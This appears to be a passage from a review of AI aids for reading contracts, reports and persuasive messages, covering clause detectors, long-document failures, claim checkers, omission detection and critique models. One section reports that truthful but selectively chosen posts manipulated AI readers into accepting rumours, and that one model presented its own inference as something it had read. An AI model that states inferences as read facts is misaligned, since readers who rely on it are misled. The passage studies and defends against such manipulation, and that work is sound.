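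Juttu and colleagues used this dataset to compare models they had trained on labelled clauses with models given only written instructions. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), Badhe and Tiwari had a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, work from the official definitions of the unfair categories.

In *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*, Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of harm, terms that cost shoppers money. One website offered a free gadget, but its terms signed buyers up for an $86-a-month fitness app subscription that the payment page did not mention. Their browser plug-in, TermLens, reads a shop's terms and warns the user about clauses like this. On a payment page, it warns only about terms that the page doesn't show.

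Papers in this field usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful clauses the tool catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table gives their results as miss rates and false alarm rates, some of them calculated from the other published scores.

| Detector | Harmful share of test clauses | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained (Juttu and colleagues) | 52% | 11% | 12% | 89 |
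| GPT-4o, instructions only (Juttu and colleagues) | 11% | 11% | 26% | 44 |
| o3-mini, instructions only (Juttu and colleagues) | 11% | 9% | 15% | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, instructions only (Badhe and Tiwari) | 49% | 5% | 41% | 80 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only (Tsai and colleagues) | 51% | 3% | 34% | 83 |
| GPT-4o, trained (Tsai and colleagues) | 51% | 8% | 2% | 95 |

F1 is a poor guide here because it depends heavily on the share of test clauses that are unfair. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scores 31 points higher than o3-mini, but Juttu and colleagues' scores imply that about half of BERT's test clauses were unfair, compared with 11 per cent of o3-mini's. If BERT had the same error rates on o3-mini's mix of clauses, it would score about 63, only five points ahead.

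At the rates in the table, if o3-mini checked a contract with 200 clauses, 22 of them unfair, it would flag about 20 of the unfair clauses and 27 fair ones. The reader would then have 47 clauses to look at instead of 200. But if the tool's misses are independent, it will miss at least one unfair clause in 87 per cent of such contracts, so a low miss rate per clause doesn't mean that the unflagged clauses are all fair.

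With instructions alone, the models in the table tend to flag too much. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 162 of 171 unfair clauses, but it also flagged 74 of 179 lawful ones, including about half of those on liability and the scope of the service. These lawful clauses were harder than average because Badhe and Tiwari chose ones that contained the vocabulary of unfair clauses. They then had a stronger model study the errors on 480 labelled clauses and write 11 rules, with exceptions to be checked before violations. With these rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's F1 score rose from 80 to 86. Tsai and colleagues had even better results with training. After GPT-4o was trained on only 244 labelled examples, its false alarm rate fell from 34 to 2 per cent, although it missed more harmful terms than before.

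Tsai and colleagues then ran the trained model on 1.9 million terms from 8,979 shopping websites. It flagged about 10,000 terms, or 0.5 per cent, and found at least one non-legal term of this kind on 42 per cent of the popular sites. At the false alarm rate from the test, harmless terms alone would have produced about 44,000 warnings, so false alarms must be much rarer on ordinary terms than on the test terms. This is good for users, but it also means we can't use the test to estimate how many of the 10,000 warnings were correct.

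### Whether readers understand more

An accurate digest is of little use if the reader doesn't take it in. To test TermSight, Huang and colleagues asked 20 people to read the terms of service of Reddit and Poshmark, a shopping site, with the sites' names disguised. Each site had 14 or 15 policies. Participants spent ten minutes on each site, using TermSight for one and a plain reader with a table of contents for the other. They then answered six multiple-choice questions, which they could answer fully only from the original text.

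Nineteen of the 20 people in the study preferred TermSight. The participants found reading easier with it and were more willing to read, and they rated it better on all seven ratings. But they answered an average of 2.00 questions correctly with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They recalled slightly more facts with it, 1.54 compared with 1.30, but this difference could easily be chance. A study of this size could have missed a gain of around half a question, though it would probably have detected a gain as large as the improvement people felt.

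The quality of TermSight's output doesn't seem to explain this, since Huang and colleagues found few errors when they checked it. They suggest that the summaries may have drawn attention away from the original text or been too short to convey enough. They put more weight on the amount of relevant material. TermSight divided the social media site's terms into 759 passages and marked 172 of them as relevant, including the six that readers needed for the questions. Even a reader who skipped all the others would have had only about three and a half seconds for each relevant passage in ten minutes, which may be far too little to absorb them.

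Some participants compared TermSight's first few summaries with the original text to decide how far to trust it. One read everything at first, found the summaries good and then relied on them much more. Checking the first few is sensible, but it can only reveal fairly common errors. If 4 per cent of the classifications are wrong, someone who checks ten has about a two in three chance of finding no errors.

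Freiberger and colleagues evaluated PRISMe through interviews with 22 people in two German cities. Participants tried the tool on a news site and PayPal, compared four online bookshops with equal prices but different privacy practices, and then explored sites of their own choice. All said the simpler language improved their understanding, but the study did not test comprehension, and TermSight's results show that such impressions can differ widely from test scores. Several participants doubted whether PRISMe's statements came from the policy, and six wanted links to the relevant passages.

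### A risk in an annual report

People mostly read a contract to find out what is in it, but they usually read a company's annual report to make a judgement, such as whether to sell the shares. An aid can find every important fact in the report and still fail at that judgement.

Early results on company reports were encouraging. In *Bloated Disclosures*, a 2023 working paper, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had ChatGPT summarise sections of annual reports and transcripts of earnings calls. The summaries were far shorter than the originals, and their tone explained share price reactions better than the tone of the originals did. They used the amount of text that ChatGPT could remove as a measure of "bloat", and found that more bloated reports were associated with less efficient share prices. But a summary can capture a report's overall tone and still omit a paragraph that should change an investor's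 mind.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested how much one paragraph in a company's annual report influences a model's recommendation. For each of twelve US companies, they wrote a paragraph describing a specific risk, such as a costly legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They checked that it was consistent with the rest of the annual report and inserted it into a shortened version. They also made five control versions, each with a neutral paragraph of the same length in its place. They measured the risk paragraph's influence as the model's probability of recommending a sale when it was included, minus the average probability for the five controls.

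They then lengthened the document from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 (roughly 95,000 words) by adding accounting and legal text that had nothing to do with the company. A token is a word or part of a word. Because the added text was irrelevant, a rational reader would react to the risk just as strongly at every length. In a separate test, Liu and Liu asked the model directly about the risk to see whether it could still find the details.

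| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the probability of "sell" (percentage points) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Companies for which the model finds the risk when asked | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

These figures are for their main model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is small by current standards. Inserting any paragraph changes a model's answer slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant ones for comparison. At 32,000 tokens and above, the paragraph about the risk had no more effect than the irrelevant ones. The model could still state the loan condition and how close the company was to breaching it, but this no longer affected its recommendation.

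The risk still had some effect on the model's answers. When Liu and Liu varied its severity in seven steps, from almost harmless to near default, the model ranked a pair of risks in the right order 93 per cent of the time in short documents and 79 per cent in the longest. The effect of severity on its answer shrank much more. Moving from the mildest to the gravest version raised the probability of "sell" by 23 points in a short document but only 4 points in a long one. An investor who used this model on a long report would get almost the same advice whether the risk was minor or close to default.

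Larger models did better. The risk's effect on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters fell from 10.5 points in the shortest documents to 3.4 at 128,000 tokens, which was about its effect on the smaller model in the shortest documents. Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, estimated the probability that the company would default within a year. The risk raised this estimate by 6.1 points in the shortest documents and 3.2 in the longest, where its effect was no longer distinguishable from that of an irrelevant paragraph. With only twelve companies, that decline could be due to chance. The risk's influence also fell in Llama and Gemma models, which come from other developers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper commercial model, also began to miss the risk itself, finding it for only seven of the twelve companies in the longest documents. Liu and Liu did not test the strongest models now available,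 which may still take a risk into account in much longer documents.

They also tested real disclosures from 20 annual reports, comparing the model's judgement with and without the original passage. On the 16 that were clearly bad news, removing the passage from a short excerpt changed the 27-billion-parameter model's judgement by 4.2 points. Across all 20 complete reports, removing it made no difference on average, although the model could find the facts in every case. This result is harder to interpret than the one with planted risks, because a full report contains other information about the company that might justify giving the passage less weight. The test with planted risks rules out that explanation because all the added text is irrelevant.

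### Why a tool can quote a fact and ignore it

A language model can answer "What does the report say about the loan conditions?" by going back to the passage that matches the question. "Should I sell?" doesn't point to any particular passage, so to answer it well, the model must consider the loan conditions without being asked about them, along with everything else in the document that matters. A person can make the same mistake. A tenant may remember the pet clause when someone asks about pets, but not think of her dog when deciding whether to sign.

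Liu and Liu examined the main model's internal workings to find where the fact was lost. The model represented the risk at the paragraph about equally well in short and long documents. They found no trace specific to the risk just before the model gave its recommendation, even in short documents where the risk clearly affected the answer. This suggests that the model draws on information stored earlier in the text when it makes its judgement, and that it does so less effectively as the document grows.

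The model draws on earlier text in two ways. It uses attention, which can look back at any earlier word, and it keeps a running summary of everything read so far. The summary has a fixed size, so every additional page leaves less room for the rest.

Liu and Liu measured the role of the summary by having the model read two documents that were identical except for the risk paragraph, and swapping the running summaries just after it. When the model had read the risk but carried the summary from the document without it, the paragraph lost about 65 per cent of its influence. When the model had not read the risk but carried the summary from the document that contained it, 44 per cent of the influence still appeared. Blocking attention to the paragraph removed 44 to 48 per cent. Both routes, the summary and attention to the paragraph, therefore matter, but the figures are rough because swapping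 summaries between two harmless documents also disturbed the answers. The shares need not add up to 100 per cent, since the two routes affect each other.

Document length seems to matter more than the distance between the paragraph describing the risk and the question. In an 8,000-token document, moving that paragraph from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made almost no difference. Keeping it 1,000 tokens away but lengthening the document to 32,000 tokens reduced its influence. Many language models have no running summary of this kind, and it is less clear how facts in the text influence their judgements.

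The result shows that an aid can quote an obscure footnote correctly and still give advice that ignores it. Listeners who see the quotation will tend to assume that the advice takes the footnote into account. But the aid has completed only two of the three steps in processing a disclosure: it has found the fact and extracted it, but not combined it with the rest. A better test than checking the quotation is to delete the footnote and see whether the advice changes.

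### Putting the fact back into the judgement

Liu and Liu tried several ways of restoring the risk's lost influence. One was a common method for long documents, in which the model reads one section at a time, takes notes and then judges from the notes. With this method, the risk had no influence at any document length, even when the whole document fit into one section. In documents of 2,000 tokens, the model left the risk out of its notes every time. It had limited space for each section's notes and filled it with revenue, expenses and cash before it reached the risk.

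Repeating the risk paragraph word for word just before the final question had little effect. Extra reasoning didn't help either, at least in Qwen3.8-max, the only model on which Liu and Liu tried it. In short documents, extra reasoning even reduced the influence of the risk, from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9.

Liu and Liu found one method that worked. They first asked the model for the report's details on the specific risk, including the amounts and current status. They then placed its answer directly before the question about selling, with the full document still available. At 128,000 tokens, the risk now raised the probability of "sell" by 8.5 points, and did so for all twelve companies. When they inserted the risks into complete annual reports, the increase was 4.3 points, compared with roughly zero when the model read the report in the usual way. A restatement that Liu and Liu wrote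 themselves worked as well as the model's own. The benefit seems to come from having a compact, structured answer to a specific question, although the experiments don't establish which of its features matters most.

An aid that restores a fact's influence by placing it next to the decision may make the model overreact to it. The 8.5 points are more than twice the 3.2 that the same model gave to the same risk in a short document without help, though there is no correct figure to check them against. Liu and Liu also did not test an aid that restates 20 facts, some good and some bad. Those facts might crowd each other out, as happened in the original text.

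The repair also depends on asking about the right risk. Liu and Liu knew what they had planted, but an investor with a new report doesn't know what to look for. An aid could work through a standard list of questions about loan conditions, lawsuits, major customers and so on, much as PrivacyCheck does for privacy policies. Risks on the list would have a good chance of affecting the advice, but the aid would have to take account of any other risk without being asked about it. Whoever wrote the list would therefore have considerable influence over what the aid recommends.

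## Checking true statements and spotting what was left out

A digest repeats whatever the sender wrote, true or false. To check whether the statements are true, an aid has to consult other sources, and some tools now do this automatically. These tools can be very good at catching false statements, but they offer little protection against a sender who misleads using only true ones.

### One claim at a time

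A claim checker splits a text into short statements that each make a single claim. It then looks for evidence on each one, perhaps in a source document or on the web, and returns a verdict such as "supported" or "contradicted". Many checkers also combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

The method works best with figures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called VeriFin, which takes numbers from company filings and passes each claim to a program that checks the logic and arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. *SoK* describes the evidence on splitting ordinary prose into claims as mixed, because splitting introduces its own errors.

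Splitting also removes context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a fault only if restoring it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. That is reasonable for a tool that labels claims, but it overlooks many omissions that matter to readers. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article that reports that clinical trials found a drug effective but does not mention that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was paid for by the manufacturer. The sentence would still be true with those facts restored, but few readers would give it the same weight.

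A claim checker would not detect the omission when a firm runs twenty trials of its device and publishes only the eight favourable ones. It looks up each of the eight, confirms that the trial took place and came out as described, and returns eight verdicts of "supported". A listener who ignores the missing twelve still puts the probability that the device works at 0.92, when she should put it at 0.08. A better checker would not help her, because all eight verdicts are already correct. Her mistake is to treat the eight trials as if they were all the firm ran, and checking each claim separately cannot reveal that.

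The order of true statements can also mislead. For *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) reordered the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence. FactScore, a checker that breaks a text into the smallest facts it can, did no better than a coin toss at telling accurate summaries from rearranged ones. The language model it used, GPT-4o mini, did somewhat better when it read each summary whole, ranking the accurate one higher about 64 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events, and it beat the claim-by-claim methods by over 8 per cent. Their checker can catch rearranged events, but it would not find the twelve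 missing trials.

### Thirteen people in a café

Perhaps an AI that reads everything together would notice when true statements don't support the conclusion they suggest. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They used 1,090 rumours that spread on Twitter during six news events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. Some of the rumours were false, and others had never been verified. For each one, an AI reader saw a short series of posts that were individually truthful but together suggested the rumour was true.

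The reader first reported what it concluded from the posts and how confident it was. Hu and colleagues then showed the reader the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. The right answer was no, but twelve of the fourteen models tested as readers said yes more than 65 per cent of the time. The rates ranged from 42 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 92 per cent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

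In the Sydney case, the posts described hostages visible through the café windows and gave a count of 13 people. One reader reported, with a confidence of 0.88, that "multiple sources indicate 13 hostages". No post identified all 13 people as hostages. The reader had inferred that they were, but reported it as something it had read.

These beliefs seem to have come from the posts rather than the models' general knowledge. In a separate test on 158 of the rumours, Qwen3-8B called 6 per cent of them true without the posts and 60 per cent with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 20 and 89 per cent.

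Adding more readers or a reviewer helped little. When five readers voted, the majority accepted 60 to 75 per cent of the rumours, depending on the model family. Another model, which reviewed the posts and the five readers' reports, accepted 58 to 70 per cent. All five readers had seen the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. A listener who asks three AI aids about the same document should expect the same problem.

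These results probably overstate how easily such posts would mislead the best current models. Most of the fourteen models tested were small or old, and they had to answer "true" or "false" with no way to say that they were unsure. Hu and colleagues also ran no comparison with human readers, who might have done no better. But greater capability alone may not be enough to protect a model. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models rated their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.9 to 3.9 after it read invented evidence for them. A claim checker with good sources might catch some of that invented evidence, but Hu and colleagues' posts contained nothing false for it to catch.

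### Does any post establish the conclusion?

One possible defence is to look for the post that influences the reader most. Hu and colleagues found that removing this post reversed a "true" verdict on a rumour in 15.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.8 per cent when they removed a post at random. But when they built stories whose conclusions followed from the evidence, the models responded to individual posts in much the same way. A post can be influential because it is good evidence, so influence alone can't show that the reader is being misled.

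Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that instead checks how well each post supports a conclusion. A language model classifies the post as establishing the conclusion if accurate, merely suggesting it, counting against it, or having no bearing on it. In their example, reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals suggest that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice establishes it.

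The monitor then measures how strongly the posts favour the conclusion. It counts the posts that establish or suggest it, subtracts the number that count against it, and divides by half the number of posts, rounded up. It limits the resulting score to between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the conclusion, the monitor raises an alarm. For example, if four of the six Sydney posts suggest that there are 13 hostages and the other two are irrelevant, the result is 4/3, which the monitor cuts to a score of 1, and it raises an alarm. The reader then sees a warning that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it, along with advice to answer "uncertain".

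In a test with 158 rumours and 80 true claims, all presented in the same persuasive way, four models made the right decision 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often with the monitor. The smaller gains came from a version with fictional names and newly written posts, which made the events harder for the models to recognise.

The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because two-thirds of the claims were rumours and a reader that accepted nothing would have been right 66 per cent of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68 and 77 per cent in the version with fictional names, and each scored lower with real ones. The monitor found direct support for only 39 per cent of the true claims, compared with 6 per cent of the rumours, so it probably flagged most of the true claims as well. Its false alarm rate was 4.4 per cent on ordinary posts in chronological order, but those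 posts weren't meant to lead readers to a conclusion. Some of the improvement may also come from the option to answer "uncertain", which was available only with the monitor.

The monitor's main weakness is that it never combines posts. Two altitude readings can establish that a plane fell fast, though neither can alone. In the device example, no single trial establishes that the device works. Suppose the firm honestly reports all twenty trials, fourteen favourable and six not. A rational reader would be 92 per cent sure that the device works, but the monitor would give a score of 0.8 and raise the alarm, just as it would for a firm that published only its eight successes.

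### Noticing what is missing

To tell an honest firm from one that reports its trials selectively, an aid has to detect that trials are missing, so it needs some idea of what the report should contain. The right standard is what an honest sender with the same knowledge would have said, which is usually much less than everything that sender knows.

Language models have been surprisingly bad at noticing omissions, even when given the full original. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They gave fourteen models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on code. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong and asked three models to find them, the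 models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, because a model can look back at an added line but not at a gap. Their explanation is supported by the fact that scores rose by 36 per cent on average when they put a marker wherever a line was missing. Newer models may well do better, and any file comparison program could do this task perfectly. But such a program can't help when the omission is of meaning rather than exact wording.

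Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions in medical notes that AI tools draft from recorded consultations, where a missing drug allergy could be dangerous. They prepared 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. An AI judge read the transcript and scored each note. They tested eight versions of the judge. Depending on the version, it scored notes with something added or altered below the correct note 79 to 94 per cent of the time, but did so for notes with a fact removed only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where 50 is chance. Rewording the instructions and asking eight times instead of once made little difference.

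Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a list did help. The aid writes down the important facts from the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, a model drew up the list without seeing the note, and the checking was done in separate steps. In the other, the model did both in response to a single prompt, which allowed it to reason.

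| Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that scores the whole note | 92% | 6.5% |
| List and check in separate steps | 75% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 63% | 6.2% |

Fox and colleagues set the cut-offs for the two list methods after seeing the results, which may make the methods look slightly better than they are. Even so, the better one misses almost two-thirds of omissions. Doctors may not do much better. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

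Listing too many facts can cause false alarms. A crude version of the method listed about 62 facts for each consultation and flagged 98.7 per cent of the notes that had nothing wrong with them, because no real note records everything said.

### Where the list comes from

Fox and colleagues' aid had the transcript, which contained everything the note should have drawn on. A listener has no such record of what a firm knows, so her aid must get its list of possible omissions from somewhere else.

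The aid could write a checklist itself, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give reason to doubt that it would be complete. They gave models a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging whether a given word fitted the rule than at writing out all the words that did. The largest model in their main series had an F1 score of 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for writing out the words. Reasoning before answering closed the gap for GPT-5.1, but only where a simple rule defined the set, and no simple rule defines everything a buyer of a medical device should know. Reviewing the list afterwards does not help much either, since the models spotted wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. An AI-written checklist is likely to have gaps that neither the listener nor the aid will notice.

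A better list is one written before anyone knew the results. A register of clinical trials names each trial in advance, so an aid can compare the register with the firm's report and ask about any trials the report omits. But registers can be incomplete. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, point out that drug companies can run further trials after approval without registering them beforehand. They also cite a review of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41 per cent met the one-year deadline.

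An aid can also look for omissions by comparing the sender with its peers. If nine out of ten makers of similar devices say how many trials they ran, the tenth should explain why it did not. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for news. The system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with other coverage of the same events to find what it leaves out, and the one in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also writes out the missing fact. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, missing background was by far the most common problem, so the fix was usually to add it rather than rewrite the preview.

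Reading a message more closely is a poor substitute for checking it against outside material. *RCMN* (2026) tested what models can work out from a claim and a little context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message and what its author wanted, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on something omitted. Comparing a sender with its peers also has a weakness, because if every device maker hides its failed trials, none of them will stand out.

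The last option is to ask the sender. In Dai and colleagues' model, a sender can run extra tests in private and reveal only the results it likes. If the listener knows the largest number of extra tests the sender could have run, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by showing that many results. The difficulty arises when the listener doesn't know that number. The model therefore suggests that the most important question is "How many trials did you run?", and the aid should ask it before asking about any particular trial. A firm that can't legally lie must then answer or refuse, and the listener learns more from a refusal than from a report that never mentions the number. This only works if there is somebody to answer, which is rarely the case with an advertisement or a standard contract.

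### What to conclude from silence

The unravelling argument implies that the listener should assume the worst if the firm refuses or there is nobody to ask. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. In their laboratory game, a sender with private information could reveal it or keep quiet, but could not lie. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and were closely related to how much the senders withheld.

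Receivers needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough. Most people get little of it outside the laboratory, because they buy few medical devices and seldom learn what a firm left out. An aid that deals with thousands of firms could collect this feedback for all its users.

But an aid that always assumed the worst would also be wrong. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, model two innocent reasons for silence. One is that the sender may have nothing to report. Let p be the probability that the sender is informed, π the listener's prior, F the share of informed senders who would stay silent, and m the average probability that a listener would give the claim if she saw what those senders are hiding. After silence, she should believe

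((1 − p) × π + p × F × m) / (1 − p + p × F).

Suppose that half of all device makers have run a decisive study, and that 30 per cent of devices work. Of 100 firms, 15 have proof that their device works and publish it. Another 35 have proof that it doesn't and keep quiet. The remaining 50 have no study, and 15 of their devices work. So 85 firms are silent, and 15 of their devices work, or about 18 per cent. If nine firms in ten had run a study, the figure would be 4 per cent, and if only one in ten had, it would be 28 per cent, close to the original 30. The aid should therefore be more sceptical of silence when the sender is more likely to know the answer. A manufacturer's silence about how many trials it ran is more suspicious than a landlord's silence about lead in old pipes, because the manufacturer certainly knows and the landlord may not.

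The other innocent reason for silence is that disclosure can be costly. A firm may have to pay lawyers to go through its documents, or reveal a recipe to competitors. In the example of the used machines worth $100, $50 and $30, suppose that proving a machine's grade now costs its seller $15. The seller of a good machine still proves its grade, so buyers offer $40 for an unproven machine, as before. The seller of a fair machine would get only $35 after paying for the proof, so he stays silent. A buyer who assumes that silence means "poor" and offers him $30 will lose the sale.

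Costs also affect whether extra sources of information help. Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, a second sender makes the first one disclose less. A sender who is unsure whether disclosure is worth the cost expects the other to move the listener towards the truth anyway, so he stays silent. The listener can end up worse off with two senders than with one, even if the senders want opposite things. Sometimes concealment is costly instead, as when the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report deaths and injuries. A second sender then makes the first disclose more. An aid that investigates for itself acts much like a second sender, so it will probably help most where the law punishes firms for hiding things.

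## Critique models and debate between AIs

A claim checker gives a verdict, and a listener who can't repeat the check has to trust it. A critique model points to a specific flaw in a text or answer and explains it, so the listener can judge the criticism herself. In the device example, a useful critique of the firm's report might be "pages 40 and 212 describe the same trial". She can confirm this in a minute or two, but finding the repetition herself would have meant reading 300 pages.

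The case for critique models rests on the claims that judging a stated flaw takes less skill than finding it, and that finding a flaw takes less skill than producing a right answer. Suppose someone asserts that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, but a critic who tries 40 gets 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The critic doesn't need to know a better formula for primes to find this flaw, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

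Neither claim always holds. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Criticising it may raise economic questions as hard as the original one, and answering those may require climate forecasts. Criticisms about omissions are also hard to check. A critic who suspects that a firm has left out twelve trials has no page to point to, so the listener can't confirm the criticism by looking at the report.

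### Learning to criticise summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. People then wrote criticisms of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new version to imitate both the summaries and the criticisms. They also trained it to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether a criticism was helpful. Because one model did all these jobs, any knowledge available for writing summaries should also be available for criticising them. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

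To test whether the critiques helped, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half the participants also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help found about 50 per cent more flaws. The share of model-written summaries in which people found something wrong rose from 54 per cent without help to 78 per cent with it. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

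Because people might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, the researchers had some writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques. This is the closest test to a listener facing a dishonest sender, and even with help the reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The writers also judged the reviewers' other criticisms, and found about the same share valid with help (71 per cent) as without it (73 per cent). But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, around 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

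These results come from models that are small by today's standards, and people could do the task well by themselves in about ten minutes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. If this pattern holds, a critic as capable as an AI sender would not fall behind as both improve. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think it was a general law, and the results on their artificial tasks, such as addition and logic puzzles, were less clear.

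### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can only help with flaws that it states. Saunders and colleagues measured how much a model leaves out of its criticisms. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder criticisms. The model's estimates led to better choices than its criticisms did, so the estimates must have contained information that the criticisms left out. The gap was about the same for models of all sizes.

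A similar gap appeared when models had to satisfy a set of logical conditions, but the criticisms did better than the estimates on addition and reading comprehension. Part of the gap in summarisation may be harmless. For example, a model might recognise the style of a careless writer and expect a flaw without having noticed one.

An aid could report its estimate alongside its criticisms. But if it reports "this is probably wrong" without giving a reason, the listener has the same problem she had with the claim checker.

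### OpenAI's code critic

Imitating human critics limits a model to roughly what they would have written. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic of computer code, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of its work instead. Ratings have a weakness, because a rater who can't find the bug can't tell a good critique from a plausible one. The researchers therefore planted the bugs:

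1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug and writes an explanation of it. The bug must be one that an existing critic misses at least one time in three.
2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered program, already knowing what a good one should say.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these ratings.
4. The researchers train the critic to write critiques that the reward model rates highly.

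One test program was supposed to open only files inside a directory named "safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally. The 63 per cent figure is the better guide to ordinary use, although people had already caught all of those mistakes once, so the mistakes were probably easier to find than average.

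The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. This is the trade-off between an aid's miss rate and its false alarm rate. They could adjust the balance by having the system generate 28 candidate critiques and choose one using the predicted rating plus a bonus for length, but they didn't know which balance was best.

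Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. So they mainly contributed by removing false alarms, which requires enough knowledge to recognise them. A contractor with five years' experience can do this for code, but a tenant may not be able to for a lease.

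A further test used ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second person who saw its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second reviewers gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 per cent of answers rated flawless. CriticGPT was clearly finding real mistakes that people had missed, but in most of the cases it flagged, the reviewer did not think the problem was substantial.

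### Critics and answerers in 2026

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare models on mathematics problems too hard for people to mark. Eight models each wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's questions. An answer counted as correct unless a critic could show a specific error in it, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. Other models judged each alleged error, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases on which those models disagreed.

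Marro and colleagues tested whether criticism is easier than answering by comparing the eight models' work with the judgements of GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all of them.

| Model | Answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct | Critiques on which GPT-5.4 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 99% | 94% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 88% |
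| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 95% |

Across all eight models, correctness ranged from 16 to 99 per cent, but agreement on critiques ranged only from 88 to 96 per cent. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

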